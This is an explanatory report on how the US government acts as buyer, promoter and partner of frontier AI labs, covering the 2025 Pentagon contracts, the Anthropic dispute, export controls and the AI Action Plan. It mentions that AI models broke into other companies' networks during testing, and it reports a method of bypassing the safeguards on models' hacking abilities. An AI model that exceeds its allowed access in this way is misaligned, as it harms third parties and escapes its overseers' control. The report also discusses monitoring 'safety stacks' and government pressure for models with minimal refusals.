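# The US government as patron and regulator of frontier AI labs

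## What it means for a government to be both patron and regulator

Frontier AI labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, are the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. The United States government is their patron and, in part, their regulator. As a patron, it buys from the labs, promotes them, and gives them resources and access. It regulates them through a few federal bodies that can set binding rules for them, investigate them and penalise them. Since 2025 the patronage has grown quickly, but there are still few binding rules.

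Both roles predate the current administration. In October 2023 President Joe Biden signed an executive order (a directive to federal agencies that needs no vote in Congress) requiring developers of very large models to report to the government on their training and safety tests. Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. That July the Defense Department (which the administration calls the Department of War) awarded contracts to four labs, and the White House published its AI Action Plan. Relations with one of the four labs, Anthropic, then broke down. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that the Pentagon wanted Anthropic's Claude models for "all lawful uses", and that the company objected to mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic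 a supply-chain risk, which lets it bar the company's products from its own work and its contractors' work. Two courts have since reached opposite results on two versions of that designation, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). In September 2026 six companies, including Anthropic, signed a voluntary White House accord on safety controls. Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) described the accord as industry self-regulation.

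### Four kinds of patronage

Buying is the simplest form of patronage. In July 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office awarded contracts to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million (CDAO, 2025). A ceiling is the most the government may spend, not the amount it has promised or paid. The office was also working with the General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing agency, to use the whole government's buying power for AI.

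Promoting means supporting the firms through public statements and diplomacy. In February 2026 Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, led an American delegation to a summit in India. He argued there for international adoption of AI and against global governance of it, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). Both positions benefit labs that sell abroad.

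Shared research benefits both sides, because the government can offer scientists, data and computing, and the labs can offer early access to their models. *Tech industry met with White House to coordinate on Trump's science directives* (Long, 2025) reports that representatives of 24 technology companies, including Nvidia, Google and OpenAI, met Kratsios and the energy secretary in December 2025 about the Genesis Mission, Trump's order for the Energy Department and the science agencies to adopt AI. Safety testing is also partly shared research. In May 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that cover both research and tests of models before release.

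The last kind is the revolving door, in which people from the labs take government posts and officials leave to work for the labs.

Each of these creates a different kind of dependence. A buyer comes to need the product. A promoter has tied some of its reputation to the firm's success, so rebuking the firm publicly is awkward. A research partner needs the lab to keep sharing, and an official who hopes to work for a lab has a personal reason to stay on good terms with it.

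### Patronage, ownership and command

A patron can stop paying, and a firm can refuse the money. Ownership gives the government a more lasting interest, because the government gains when the firm's value rises. Command is the power to direct a firm from the inside, when the firm has no effective way to refuse.

Ownership and control of a company often go together, but a government can have one without the other. SAN's *The government may become a part-owner of OpenAI* reports that in August 2025 the government agreed to buy $8.9 billion of stock in the chipmaker Intel, nearly 10% of the company. That made it Intel's largest shareholder, but it took no seats on the board, as *US government could take a stake in OpenAI* (Thubron, 2026) notes. When Japan's Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel, the government acquired a "golden share", which carries no equity but lets it veto decisions such as plant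 closures.

Government ownership of frontier labs is so far only a proposal. SAN reported talks over a 5% government stake in OpenAI, worth nearly $43 billion at the company's valuation of $852 billion at the time. OpenAI made the offer, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, wanted rival labs to put the same share into a public fund, which would probably need an act of Congress. Asked later about stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, Trump told TIME "I might", according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. Thubron reports critics' objection that the government would then be both shareholder and regulator of the same firms. The objection also applies to patronage, though with less force. A strict rule that halved a lab's value would directly cost the government money as a shareholder, but as a customer it would lose only if the product got worse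 or disappeared.

Regulation also differs from command, even when it hurts the company being regulated, because a regulator's order rests on some legal authority and a court can decide whether that authority covers the order.

### How the roles can conflict

Suppose an agency uses an AI model to search its own software for security holes, and its analysts have built their routines around the model. Testers then find that outsiders can get past the model's safeguards and use it to write attack code. If the agency's leaders restrict the model, their own work stalls; if they leave it alone, most of the risk falls on people outside the agency. Officials can make the wrong decision here without being corrupt, because the people with a duty to act are also the ones whose work would be disrupted, and they will usually feel the disruption first.

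Something close to this happened in June 2026, though across several departments rather than within one. On 5 June Trump signed a memorandum directing the national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A week later the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter saying it needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. Press reports linked the letter to a method of bypassing the safeguards on the models' hacking abilities, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic said it could not block only foreigners at short notice and switched both models off for everyone.

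The government wanted frontier models but still quickly restricted two of them. However, the lab affected was the one already in a dispute with the Pentagon, so the episode is weak evidence of how the government would treat a lab it favoured.

The conflict can make a government harsher as well as more lenient. A buyer in a dispute over contract terms may use a power meant for another purpose. Seventeen former national security officials accused the Pentagon of roughly this in a court filing of October 2026. According to MeriTalk, they argued that the Pentagon decided to designate Anthropic first and found its reasons afterwards, and they cited its continued interest in Claude Mythos. However, the federal appeals court in Washington had already found "ample support" for the department's view that Claude posed a security risk.

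### Which federal bodies can bind a lab

Most of the federal bodies that deal with the labs cannot tell them what to do.

| Body | Part it plays | Can it bind a lab? |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Department, including CDAO | Buyer | Through contract terms, and by excluding a supplier from military work |
| General Services Administration | Buyer for the wider government | Through contract terms only |
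| Energy Department | Research partner and user | No general power over AI models |
| White House science office | Promoter and policy adviser | No |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), Commerce Department | Tester, and industry's point of contact | No; labs take part by agreement |
| Bureau of Industry and Security, Commerce Department | Export-control authority | Yes, by requiring licences, though its reach over AI models is in dispute |
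| Federal Trade Commission | Enforcer of consumer-protection and competition law | Yes, under laws that cover business in general |
| Congress | Lawmaker, and source of the purchasing money | Yes, by passing a law |

Newcomers to the subject are most likely to mistake CAISI for a regulator, since it tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick formed it in 2025 out of the former AI Safety Institute. The Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* lists its tasks, which include voluntary agreements with developers and evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons. None of the listed tasks lets it compel a test or block a release. It must also guard American technologies against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, so the government's main civilian tester of the labs' models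 also has the job of defending the labs abroad. By late November 2026 it had been renamed, as the title of NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* shows, but its work still rested on voluntary agreements.

The Pentagon's power is that of a customer, but it extends beyond the Pentagon's own purchases. Under a 2018 procurement law, it can bar a supplier from subcontracts as well as direct contracts, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Other companies must then remove the supplier's products from their military work. The law does not let the Pentagon decide what a lab trains or what it sells to the public.

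Commerce's June letter to Anthropic is the clearest recent case of a federal body binding a lab, and its legal basis is uncertain. Mayer Brown called it novel to treat an AI model as a controlled item and to treat remote access to a model as an export. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, the Bureau of Industry and Security had said that remote access to software was not an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada has sued to overturn the order. The government had not published the order when it first took effect, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026).

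On 26 June, Lutnick partly lifted the restriction, for Mythos and a set of trusted partners. The same day, another developer announced that it was releasing its new models first to a small group of partners, at the government's request. A request carries extra weight when it comes from a large customer that has just shown it can restrict a competitor's models. This is one reason a list of the government's formal powers understates its influence.

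The Federal Trade Commission can investigate and sue a lab over things like deceptive claims or unfair competition, but not over whether a model is safe to release. Congress could fill that gap. In July 2026 the Congressional Research Service described the federal approach as largely voluntary and listed mandatory testing before release as an option for legislators, with one such bill before the House. The White House has proposed legislation that would override state AI laws and create no new regulatory body, according to a machine-written, unreviewed summary in AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026).

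In October 2026, Trump also added a layer of coordination by announcing a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, with Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Clayton also oversees intelligence agencies that may become users of the labs' models.

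### The reporting duties of 2023 and their end

Biden's order came closer to a general federal rule for frontier labs than anything since. Its legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a Cold War statute from 1950 (Bloomberg Law, *Biden's AI Order Taps Cold War Crisis Powers for Tech Oversight*, 2023). The Federal Register published the full text as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023).

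The duties fell on companies that were developing, or intended to develop, "dual-use foundation models". These were broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters that could pose a serious risk to security, for example by helping a non-expert make a biological weapon or by evading human control. Such a company had to give the government three sorts of information, and keep it current:

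- its training activities, under way or planned, and how it protected them against sophisticated attackers
- who owned and held the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) and how the company secured them
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to draw out dangerous behaviour, along with any safety measures it had taken

The order based its reporting requirements on computing power until Commerce could settle a better definition. It covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters also had to report those with a theoretical speed of at least 10²⁰ operations per second. At that speed, a cluster would take 10⁶ seconds, or about twelve days, to perform 10²⁶ operations.

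These duties required companies to disclose information, but companies did not need permission to train or release a model. Biden left independent regulatory agencies, such as the Federal Trade Commission, outside the order's definition of "agency" and only encouraged them to act. He also acted as a patron in the same order by directing the Defense and Homeland Security departments to run pilot projects using large language models to find and fix flaws in government software.

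Trump revoked Biden's AI order in one line of the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), which lists 78 orders and memoranda. Its opening section covers diversity programmes, the border, climate policy and regulation in general, but does not mention AI. The administration later called Biden's AI policies "overreaching and harmful" in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The ease of the repeal shows the weakness of regulating by executive order, since a new president can end the duties with a signature, which he could not do if they were set by statute.

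The government still wanted to see models early. In June 2026 Trump signed an order that gives it 30 days to examine a new model before the developer passes it to other trusted partners. Labs take part voluntarily. The Congressional Research Service found some of the order's tasks similar to those in Biden's order.

### The question

Does being a customer, promoter and partner of the frontier labs make the government less able to act against them when the public interest requires it? If so, is the effect comparable to that of state control over firms in China?

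Critics of this closeness argue that officials who rely on the labs' products and want the labs to win an international race have reasons to regulate them leniently. They also object to secrecy. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a group of policy advocates urged Trump to publish the terms of a confidential review process that gives the government priority access to frontier systems.

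Those who favour close cooperation start from the Action Plan's premise that winning the AI race is a national security imperative, as reported in GovCIO Media's *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Secure Global Dominance*. They add that a government can hardly guard against systems it has never used. The Congressional Research Service judges that early access may also reveal dangers sooner, provided that the major developers agree to take part and the review lasts long enough to find anything.

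## What the 2025 defence contracts require of each side

The 2025 defence contracts are the most detailed public record of what frontier labs and the government have promised each other. OpenAI signed first, in June, and on 14 July the Pentagon announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Its digital and AI office, CDAO, wanted the labs to build "agentic AI workflows", in which a model carries out a series of steps on its own rather than answering single questions. The office also wanted the labs to learn more about military needs, and much of the paperwork concerns this.

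All four agreements run for two years, according to *Pentagon Awards Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI Contracts* (Bowden, 2025). OpenAI's was originally due to end in June 2026, and the Pentagon later extended it by a year, according to HigherGov, a database of federal procurement records.

### How prototype agreements differ from ordinary contracts

Most federal purchases follow the Federal Acquisition Regulation, a government-wide rulebook with standard clauses and a standard way of settling disputes. For the 2025 contracts, the Pentagon used a looser "other transaction" agreement, which lets it pay for prototypes outside that rulebook. OpenAI's award, for example, is exempt from the usual cost accounting standards and needs no subcontracting plan.

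The looser form matters most when the two sides disagree. Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, explains the difference in *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026). Under an ordinary contract, a company that disagrees with the government usually has to keep working and claim money afterwards, through a process set by the Contract Disputes Act. That Act does not cover other transactions. The parties may copy its procedures into their agreement but don't have to, so a lab can end the deal or challenge how the military uses its model only if it negotiated the right to do so.

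Some labs also supply the military through another company's product. The Pentagon has used Anthropic's Claude on classified networks through the Maven Smart System, a platform sold by the contractor Palantir. When the military uses Claude this way, a commercial agreement between Palantir and Anthropic may govern what it can do with the model, and Anthropic's own contract with the Pentagon may not fully determine the permitted uses. Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026) explains that a vendor's power to restrict use depends on the route of purchase, the type of contract and the negotiated terms.

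It is unclear how much testing the Pentagon did before it chose the four models. When DefenseScoop asked CDAO about this in the summer of 2025 for *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*, a defence official replied that the department would assess risks during the prototyping, and declined to say more. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, thought the models would probably fail the usual standards for critical military systems. She also pointed out that the Pentagon had recently halved the office that oversees its operational testing. *Elon Musk spent months slashing federal contracts* (Mathews, 2025) noted that an update had led xAI's chatbot Grok to praise Hitler a week before the July announcement.

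The official's answer is reasonable for a prototype, which is built partly to find out what goes wrong. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led the Pentagon's joint AI centre, was happy for staff to experiment, but for operational use he wanted to see both the companies' internal test results and tests by the government. His condition is more urgent now, because the prototypes became the basis for tools that the military runs on classified networks.

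### What the labs and the Pentagon exchange

A Freedom of Information Act lawsuit made more than 400 pages of the contract paperwork public in September 2026. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* describes them. The government heavily redacted many of the pages, but the main obligations are legible and go well beyond selling software.

All four agreements have an "information sharing" provision that runs in both directions. The Pentagon may give the labs:

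- datasets for measuring how well a model does on military tasks
- briefings on its missions and on the threats it faces
- its plans and strategies for adopting AI in future

The labs give the Pentagon access to their best language models and a good deal of advice. They comment on its strategy for adopting frontier AI, brief officials on how their models perform and where the technology is heading, and send engineers and policy experts to tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through a simulated crisis. Google must also lead seminars on responsible use of AI and brief the Pentagon on the AI techniques of foreign adversaries.

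Much of this is normal for a research contract. A company can hardly build a tool for intelligence analysts without learning what analysts do, and officials who have never used an AI agent need someone to show them how to use one.

The strategy advice is harder to defend. According to the contract language, the labs give feedback so that AI can be "delivered and scaled" to meet military needs. This treats as settled how much AI the Pentagon should use, a question in which the labs have an obvious interest. The four labs also see the Pentagon's future plans, so they know what to build next, which gives them an advantage over later competitors.

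The Pentagon does not regulate the labs, so any effect on regulation would be indirect. Defence officials take part in wider government decisions about AI, and some of what they know about it will have come from the companies.

Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge research fellow who studies military uses of AI, told The Intercept that the documents cast doubt on the labs' public limits. She noted that Anthropic and OpenAI both say they will not support fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, yet had signed contracts that mention work on "autonomous systems". This seems to stretch the wording a little, since an autonomous system could be a supply vehicle or a program that patches software. Anthropic also says that fully autonomous weapons were never among the uses in its Pentagon contracts. The documents better support her broader point that the labs' staff are more closely involved in military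 AI than the labs' public statements suggest.

### Who forecasts the risks

The contracts also include "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises", in which the labs predict the dangers their own future products might pose. The stated reason is that frontier labs have advanced methods of forecasting risk and a clear view of what is coming next, so they can help the Pentagon "avoid strategic surprise".

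Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, calls this a conflict of interest. She says the labs' forecasts have so far offered little evidence and have focused on risks that suit the companies, such as an AI arms race or human extinction. She wants independent assessments instead. She also doubts the labs are competent to do the job, because OpenAI and Anthropic had recently disclosed that their models broke into other companies' networks during testing.

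Both sides have a point, but they mostly address different issues. The contracts' reasoning concerns knowledge, since only the lab knows what it plans to release in six months, and an outside assessor who has not seen the model can do little more than guess. Khlaaf's argument concerns incentives, and it does not require that labs want to hide every danger. A lab may gain from forecasting that its technology will soon be immensely powerful, because this makes the product look indispensable, while it has less reason to dwell on mundane failures such as an invented fact in an intelligence summary.

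The break-ins are a problem for both arguments. They are good evidence that the labs could not contain their own systems. But a few years ago, the idea of a model hacking outside networks without being asked would have sounded speculative, so a forecast is not wrong just because it sounds like science fiction.

The Pentagon would do well to hear the labs' forecasts and check them against someone else's. The Commerce Department's testers could do some of that checking, though they too rely on the labs' cooperation. If the Pentagon hears mostly from the companies, it will probably learn less about the risks they don't want to discuss.

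### The "minimal refusal rates" dispute

One of the released documents, an updated version of OpenAI's contract numbered P00003, caused a public argument about what the company had agreed to. It required OpenAI to deliver, among other things, tested and refined "OpenAI Mission Models", meaning models built for national security work that have "minimal refusal rates". A refusal is when a model declines a request, usually because its developer has trained it to treat the request as dangerous.

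The Intercept had some reason to think the contract text discussed in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* was final. Its request had excluded drafts, and none of the documents was marked as a draft. OpenAI and the government had also both signed a separate paper, dated 6 February 2026, accepting version P00003. A Justice Department lawyer acting for the Pentagon then confirmed that the text was the executed contract.

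Hours later, after The Intercept contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew that confirmation, and some days afterwards said the document was not the final version. OpenAI says the Pentagon proposed the language in an early draft and agreed to remove it after the company rejected it. A Pentagon spokesman said the phrase did not appear in "any active Department of War contract with OpenAI".

The likeliest explanation is a records mistake, since both parties to the contract deny that the clause survived. But neither has produced the signed text that would prove it, and the two denials differ in scope. OpenAI says it *never* agreed to such language, while the Pentagon spoke only of contracts now in force. In the version of 27 February the heading about Mission Models is still there, and the government has blacked out everything beneath it. (The Intercept is also suing OpenAI over copyright, which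 it discloses in its reporting.)

Even by OpenAI's account, the Pentagon asked for a model that would rarely refuse. This fits a January 2026 strategy memo in which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Tillipman reads that phrase as covering a model's built-in safeguards as well as the wording of contracts.

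### OpenAI's amendment of February 2026

When OpenAI announced its award in June 2025, it said that every use had to be consistent with its own usage policies (Breaking Defense, 2025), so those policies limited what the military could do. Hegseth's memo later required that, within 180 days, every contract for AI services allow "any lawful use", which would leave the law as the only limit. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions and lost its place as a supplier. OpenAI signed on 27 February 2026, after a few days of negotiation that Altman later called rushed.

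OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) includes part of the contract's text. The department may use the system "for all lawful purposes", subject to conditions that mostly refer to existing law and policy. For example, the system may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. If the Pentagon changed its policy so that a weapon no longer needed human control, the restriction would seem to no longer apply to that weapon. OpenAI replies that the contract refers to laws and policies as they stand today, so a later change would not matter. Tillipman says outsiders cannot judge this without seeing the whole agreement.

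OpenAI relies more on technical controls. It provides the model only through the cloud, not on devices in the field, which it says prevents the model from powering a fully autonomous weapon. It also keeps control of its "safety stack", the software that monitors how people use the model and can block requests. OpenAI staff with security clearances stay involved in the deployment.

The amendment released to The Intercept describes that last arrangement more fully. OpenAI engineers help government employees set up and use the system, and they may work in "warfighting support settings", including the combatant commands that run military operations. OpenAI presents the engineers as a safeguard, and they may well be one, because an engineer on site can notice misuse that a monitoring program misses. But their job under the contract is to help the customer use the product, and an engineer who spends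 months doing this beside military staff may find it hard to report them.

The amendment also has a section titled "System Oversight", which the government redacted in full. The Intercept found no such section in the Google and xAI documents it received. Its absence is weak evidence that those companies have less oversight, because the government had not yet released their contracts for classified networks.

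Public criticism soon led OpenAI to propose changes to the deal. Users organised a boycott, and hundreds of employees at OpenAI and Google signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position. On 2 March OpenAI published new language stating that the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals", including tracking people through personal data bought from commercial sellers. OpenAI also said that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a separate agreement to use its services. A day later the two sides had reportedly not yet signed the revision, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to address surveillance concerns* (2026).

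How much the new wording prevents depends on who defines its terms. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, thought the language was an improvement if both sides acted in good faith. In comments quoted in thezvi's *A Tale of Three Contracts*, he also described how a hostile Pentagon lawyer might get around it. The contract cites the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which uses "surveillance" in a technical sense, roughly the interception of communications. The lawyer could therefore argue that searching purchased location records is not surveillance. The lawyer could also argue that "tracking" and "monitoring" mean watching someone over time, so neither term covers a single search for everyone who visited a particular mosque and booked a trip to New York.

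Carson did not claim that the Pentagon reads the contract this way, but the exercise shows why Tillipman thinks the important question is who has the authority to interpret the text. Anthropic reportedly wanted to keep the power to enforce its own limits, while OpenAI accepted limits that the government interprets. OpenAI says its safety stack compensates for this.

### The classified-network agreements of May 2026

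On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon widened its list of suppliers for classified work. The War Department's official release now lists eight companies: SpaceX (which had by then taken over xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Some news reports count only seven because the first press release omitted Oracle, which the Pentagon added a few hours later, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026).

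The agreements cover networks that hold secret data and the more restricted systems above them. The companies provide their AI for "lawful operational use", so Hegseth's standard has become the common one. However, a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some of the companies were still finalising their contracts, and the announcements did not disclose what the government would pay, if anything.

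The Pentagon wanted more suppliers because it had come to rely on one. Emil Michael, its chief technology officer, said that day that it was "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner", a clear reference to Anthropic. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that commanders depended so heavily on Claude that, if Anthropic told the military to stop using it, the administration would use government powers to keep it until a replacement was ready.

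Having eight suppliers makes the government less dependent on any one company, which should make it easier to punish one of them, but it does not reduce the government's dependence on frontier AI as a whole. By May, within five months of the launch of GenAI.mil, the Defense Department's own AI platform, more than 1.3 million department personnel had used it. A rule that slowed down every lab equally would affect all of these users, and switching suppliers would not help.

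### How much money is at stake

The headline sums make the labs look more dependent on the Pentagon than they are. A ceiling of $200 million over two years averages at most $100 million a year. At the end of 2025 OpenAI's revenue was running at about $20 billion a year and Anthropic's at about $9 billion:

| Lab | Annual revenue rate, end of 2025 | Most the 2025 contract could add per year | Share |
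|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $20 billion | $100 million | 0.5% |
| Anthropic | $9 billion | $100 million | 1.1% |

The share was somewhat larger when OpenAI signed. Its revenue was then running at $10 billion a year, according to The Express Tribune, so the contract could have brought in 1% of that.

Actual payments may be far smaller than the ceiling. When it made the award, the Pentagon obligated (legally committed) only $1,999,998 to OpenAI, about 1% of the ceiling. HigherGov's record showed $1,999,999 at the end of March 2026. HigherGov lists OpenAI's lesser-known agreement with US Cyber Command, for training on an AI platform, at $3.5 million, all of it obligated. The public record may leave out classified work or money that reaches a lab through a contractor, so the $2 million may not be everything OpenAI has earned from the military.

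Across the whole government the gap between commitments and ceilings is also wide, if less extreme. Brookings' *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* puts obligations under federal AI contracts at $7.2 billion and their potential value at $91.8 billion, nearly all of it at the Defense Department. That makes the committed share about 8%. The count covers 1,743 contracts with vendors of all kinds, so most of this is not money for frontier labs. Many vendors held only one or two contracts, which Brookings takes as a sign that the government is still experimenting. (Amazon, one of the eight companies in the May agreements, is a donor to Brookings.)

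The labs began by selling their products to civilian agencies for almost nothing. The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates one price for the whole government through a programme called OneGov. In August 2025, GSA (2025) announced that any agency could have ChatGPT Enterprise for $1, and Anthropic matched the price that month, according to MeriTalk. The following month, GSA (2025) offered xAI's Grok at 42 cents per agency. Google's Gemini costs 47 cents on GSA's current price list.

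No lab covers its costs at those prices. The aim was more likely to get civil servants used to the product, and the next round of deals is consistent with that. In September 2026 OpenAI began charging for use, at half its normal rate, under a 27-month agreement. It also waived a licence fee that is normally $15 per user per month, according to OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026). Anthropic currently offers a 40% discount on usage. A GSA official called charging by use "the next logical step" now that agencies were building AI into their regular operations.

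The General Services Administration credits its AI agreements with about $1.4 billion in savings. The saving depends on what agencies would otherwise have bought, and many would surely have bought less at full price. Judging by this figure, the labs still seem to have given the civilian government much more than they have received from it.

Federal money makes up around 1% of a lab's revenue, so threatening to withdraw it gives the government only modest leverage, although a lab that loses the Pentagon's approval may lose other customers too. The government's own dependence on the labs is probably the bigger problem. It has built their products into the daily work of a very large number of people, at prices so low that agencies had little reason to hold back.

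### Can a buyer do a regulator's work?

The case for regulating through purchasing is partly sound. The Defense Department buys more technology than any other part of the federal government, and Axios' *AI policy's new power center* (2026) argued that its conditions can become general rules that apply beyond military products. A buyer can also move faster than Congress. Without a new law, the Pentagon could refuse to pay until a lab handed over its test results, opened its systems to inspection or agreed to report accidents promptly.

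Tillipman calls the present approach "regulation by contract" and considers it badly inadequate. A contract binds only those who sign it, so OpenAI's clause on surveillance places no duty on Google or xAI. The public has no formal part in writing it, and the parties can change it when they like. A backlash prompted the March changes to OpenAI's deal, which Altman announced on social media. She is unhappy with both the process and the precedent, whatever the merits of the new wording.

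The most disputed terms in these contracts, on surveillance and autonomous weapons, restrain the government rather than the labs. The lab is supposed to enforce them against its own customer, but it has few effective ways to do so. The government decides in the moment what is lawful, and a dispute process would take months or years to reach a decision, which would usually be an award of money. OpenAI says it could terminate the contract if the Pentagon broke the terms, but by then the forbidden use would already have happened. The reported plan to hold on to Claude also suggests that the government might not let a lab leave.

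Technical controls could work better because they can stop a use before it happens. Tillipman thinks the safety stack may be OpenAI's most meaningful protection. In a separate paper, Tillipman (2026) suggests that control over the cloud deployment might constrain the Pentagon more in practice than the written prohibitions Anthropic wanted. But the contract allows all lawful purposes, while OpenAI says it has full discretion over its safeguards. The published terms do not settle which prevails if the safety stack blocks a lawful request, though Hegseth's memo leaves little doubt that the Pentagon would want the request to go through.

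Terms that bind the labs themselves would deal with testing, security and access for auditors. The more serious failure, Tillipman finds, is that the government has not secured enough transparency or audit rights when it buys AI through commercial routes. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, has found a related weakness. It recommended that four agencies, including the Defense Department and the GSA, require their officials to collect lessons from AI purchases systematically so that other agencies can use them, and all four agreed. A buyer standing in for a regulator needs to keep track of what it learns from one case to the next, as a good regulator would.

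A determined buyer could fix much of this by writing audit rights into the next contract and hiring testers to use them. But a buyer's interests are narrower than the public's. The Pentagon has strong reason to care whether a model leaks secrets or gives a commander bad information. It has much less reason to care whether the same lab's public chatbot helps a stranger plan a cyberattack, and its contract would not normally cover that chatbot.

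So far the government has also used its purchasing power mainly to loosen the labs' restrictions. Hegseth's memo does this for defence. In early 2026 the GSA proposed a similar clause for civilian agencies, under which an AI system could not refuse a lawful request because of its developer's policies. A respectable argument for such rules is that voters can remove a government but not a company's policy team. But the rules take away safeguards that the labs adopted voluntarily, and Congress has not replaced them.

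Competition among the labs makes the pressure hard to resist. Altman told his staff that OpenAI hoped to have models good enough that the government would accept them "even if our safety stack annoys them". He expected at least one rival, presumably xAI, to offer the Pentagon whatever it wanted.

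## The AI Action Plan and federal science partnerships

On 23 July 2025, nine days after the Pentagon announced its contracts with four labs, the Trump administration published an AI policy for the whole government, the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025). Three officials signed the introduction: Michael Kratsios of the White House science office; David Sacks, the special adviser on AI and cryptocurrency; and Marco Rubio, as national security adviser. They described the plan's contents as "policy recommendations that this Administration can deliver".

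The AI Action Plan's recommendations have no legal force. Each takes effect only when the president signs an order, an agency uses its existing powers, or Congress passes a law or approves funding. None would place a general safety duty on AI developers.

*America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), an audit by the Wilson Center, a Washington research institute, counted 103 recommendations in the plan. By 27 August 2026 the administration had completed seven, partly carried out 54 and started on nine. The auditors could not verify the other 33 from public evidence. They counted an item as complete once an agency had produced some public output, such as guidance or a new programme, which is a much lower standard than a working data centre.

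The items that matter most for this subject either help the labs, loosen oversight of them or build the government's capacity to oversee them. Their wording varies a good deal in strength, as the copy of the full text in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) shows:

| Effect | Operative wording | Position in the Wilson Center's audit |
|---|---|---|
| Helps the labs | "Expand the use of" a fast-track permit process for data centres | Two projects in the process; no proof yet of quicker permits |
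| Helps the labs | "Make Federal lands available" for data centres | Four Energy Department sites selected; none finished |
| Helps the labs | "Establish and operationalize" an export programme | 78 applications; no packages named |
| Helps the labs | "Mandate" that agencies give suitable staff access to frontier models | Purchasing agreements in place |
| Loosens oversight | "Launch a Request for Information" on rules that hinder AI | Issued in September 2025 |
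| Loosens oversight | "Limit funding" where a state's AI rules may make it less effective | Executive order of December 2025 linked grants to state AI laws |
| Loosens oversight | "Review all" earlier Federal Trade Commission investigations | Not discussed |
| Builds oversight | "Evaluate" frontier models "in partnership with" their developers | An active testing programme at CAISI |
| Builds oversight | "Require" screening of DNA orders by federally funded researchers | No new enforcement mechanism found |

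### Help for the labs

The White House used the AI Action Plan's strongest verb for federal adoption, where it wanted agencies to "mandate" access to frontier language models, "to the maximum extent practicable", for every employee whose work could benefit from them. It also wanted the Defense Department to list tasks that AI could automate and, after successfully automating one, to try to "permanently transition" to the AI version as quickly as it could. An office that gives up the manual way of doing a job will find it hard to stop using the model later, even for good reasons.

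The data-centre measures help the labs less directly. Labs need enormous amounts of computing to train and run their models, so quicker and cheaper construction benefits them even when another company owns the building. Federal law normally requires agencies to study a project's environmental effects before approving it. The White House recommended new "categorical exclusions", which let whole classes of project skip most of that study. It also recommended wider use of FAST-41, which coordinates federal permits for large projects. It proposed only to "explore the need for" a nationwide water permit.

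The developer QTS's expansion of a data-centre campus in Richmond was the first data-centre project to enter FAST-41, followed by a technology campus in Ohio. The federal energy regulator also ordered all six regional grid operators to justify or reform their rules for connecting data centres and other very large users. But the Wilson Center found no completed data centres or extra power that anyone could credit to the plan. It blames the general difficulty of building infrastructure in the United States more than the administration, which seems fair after only a year.

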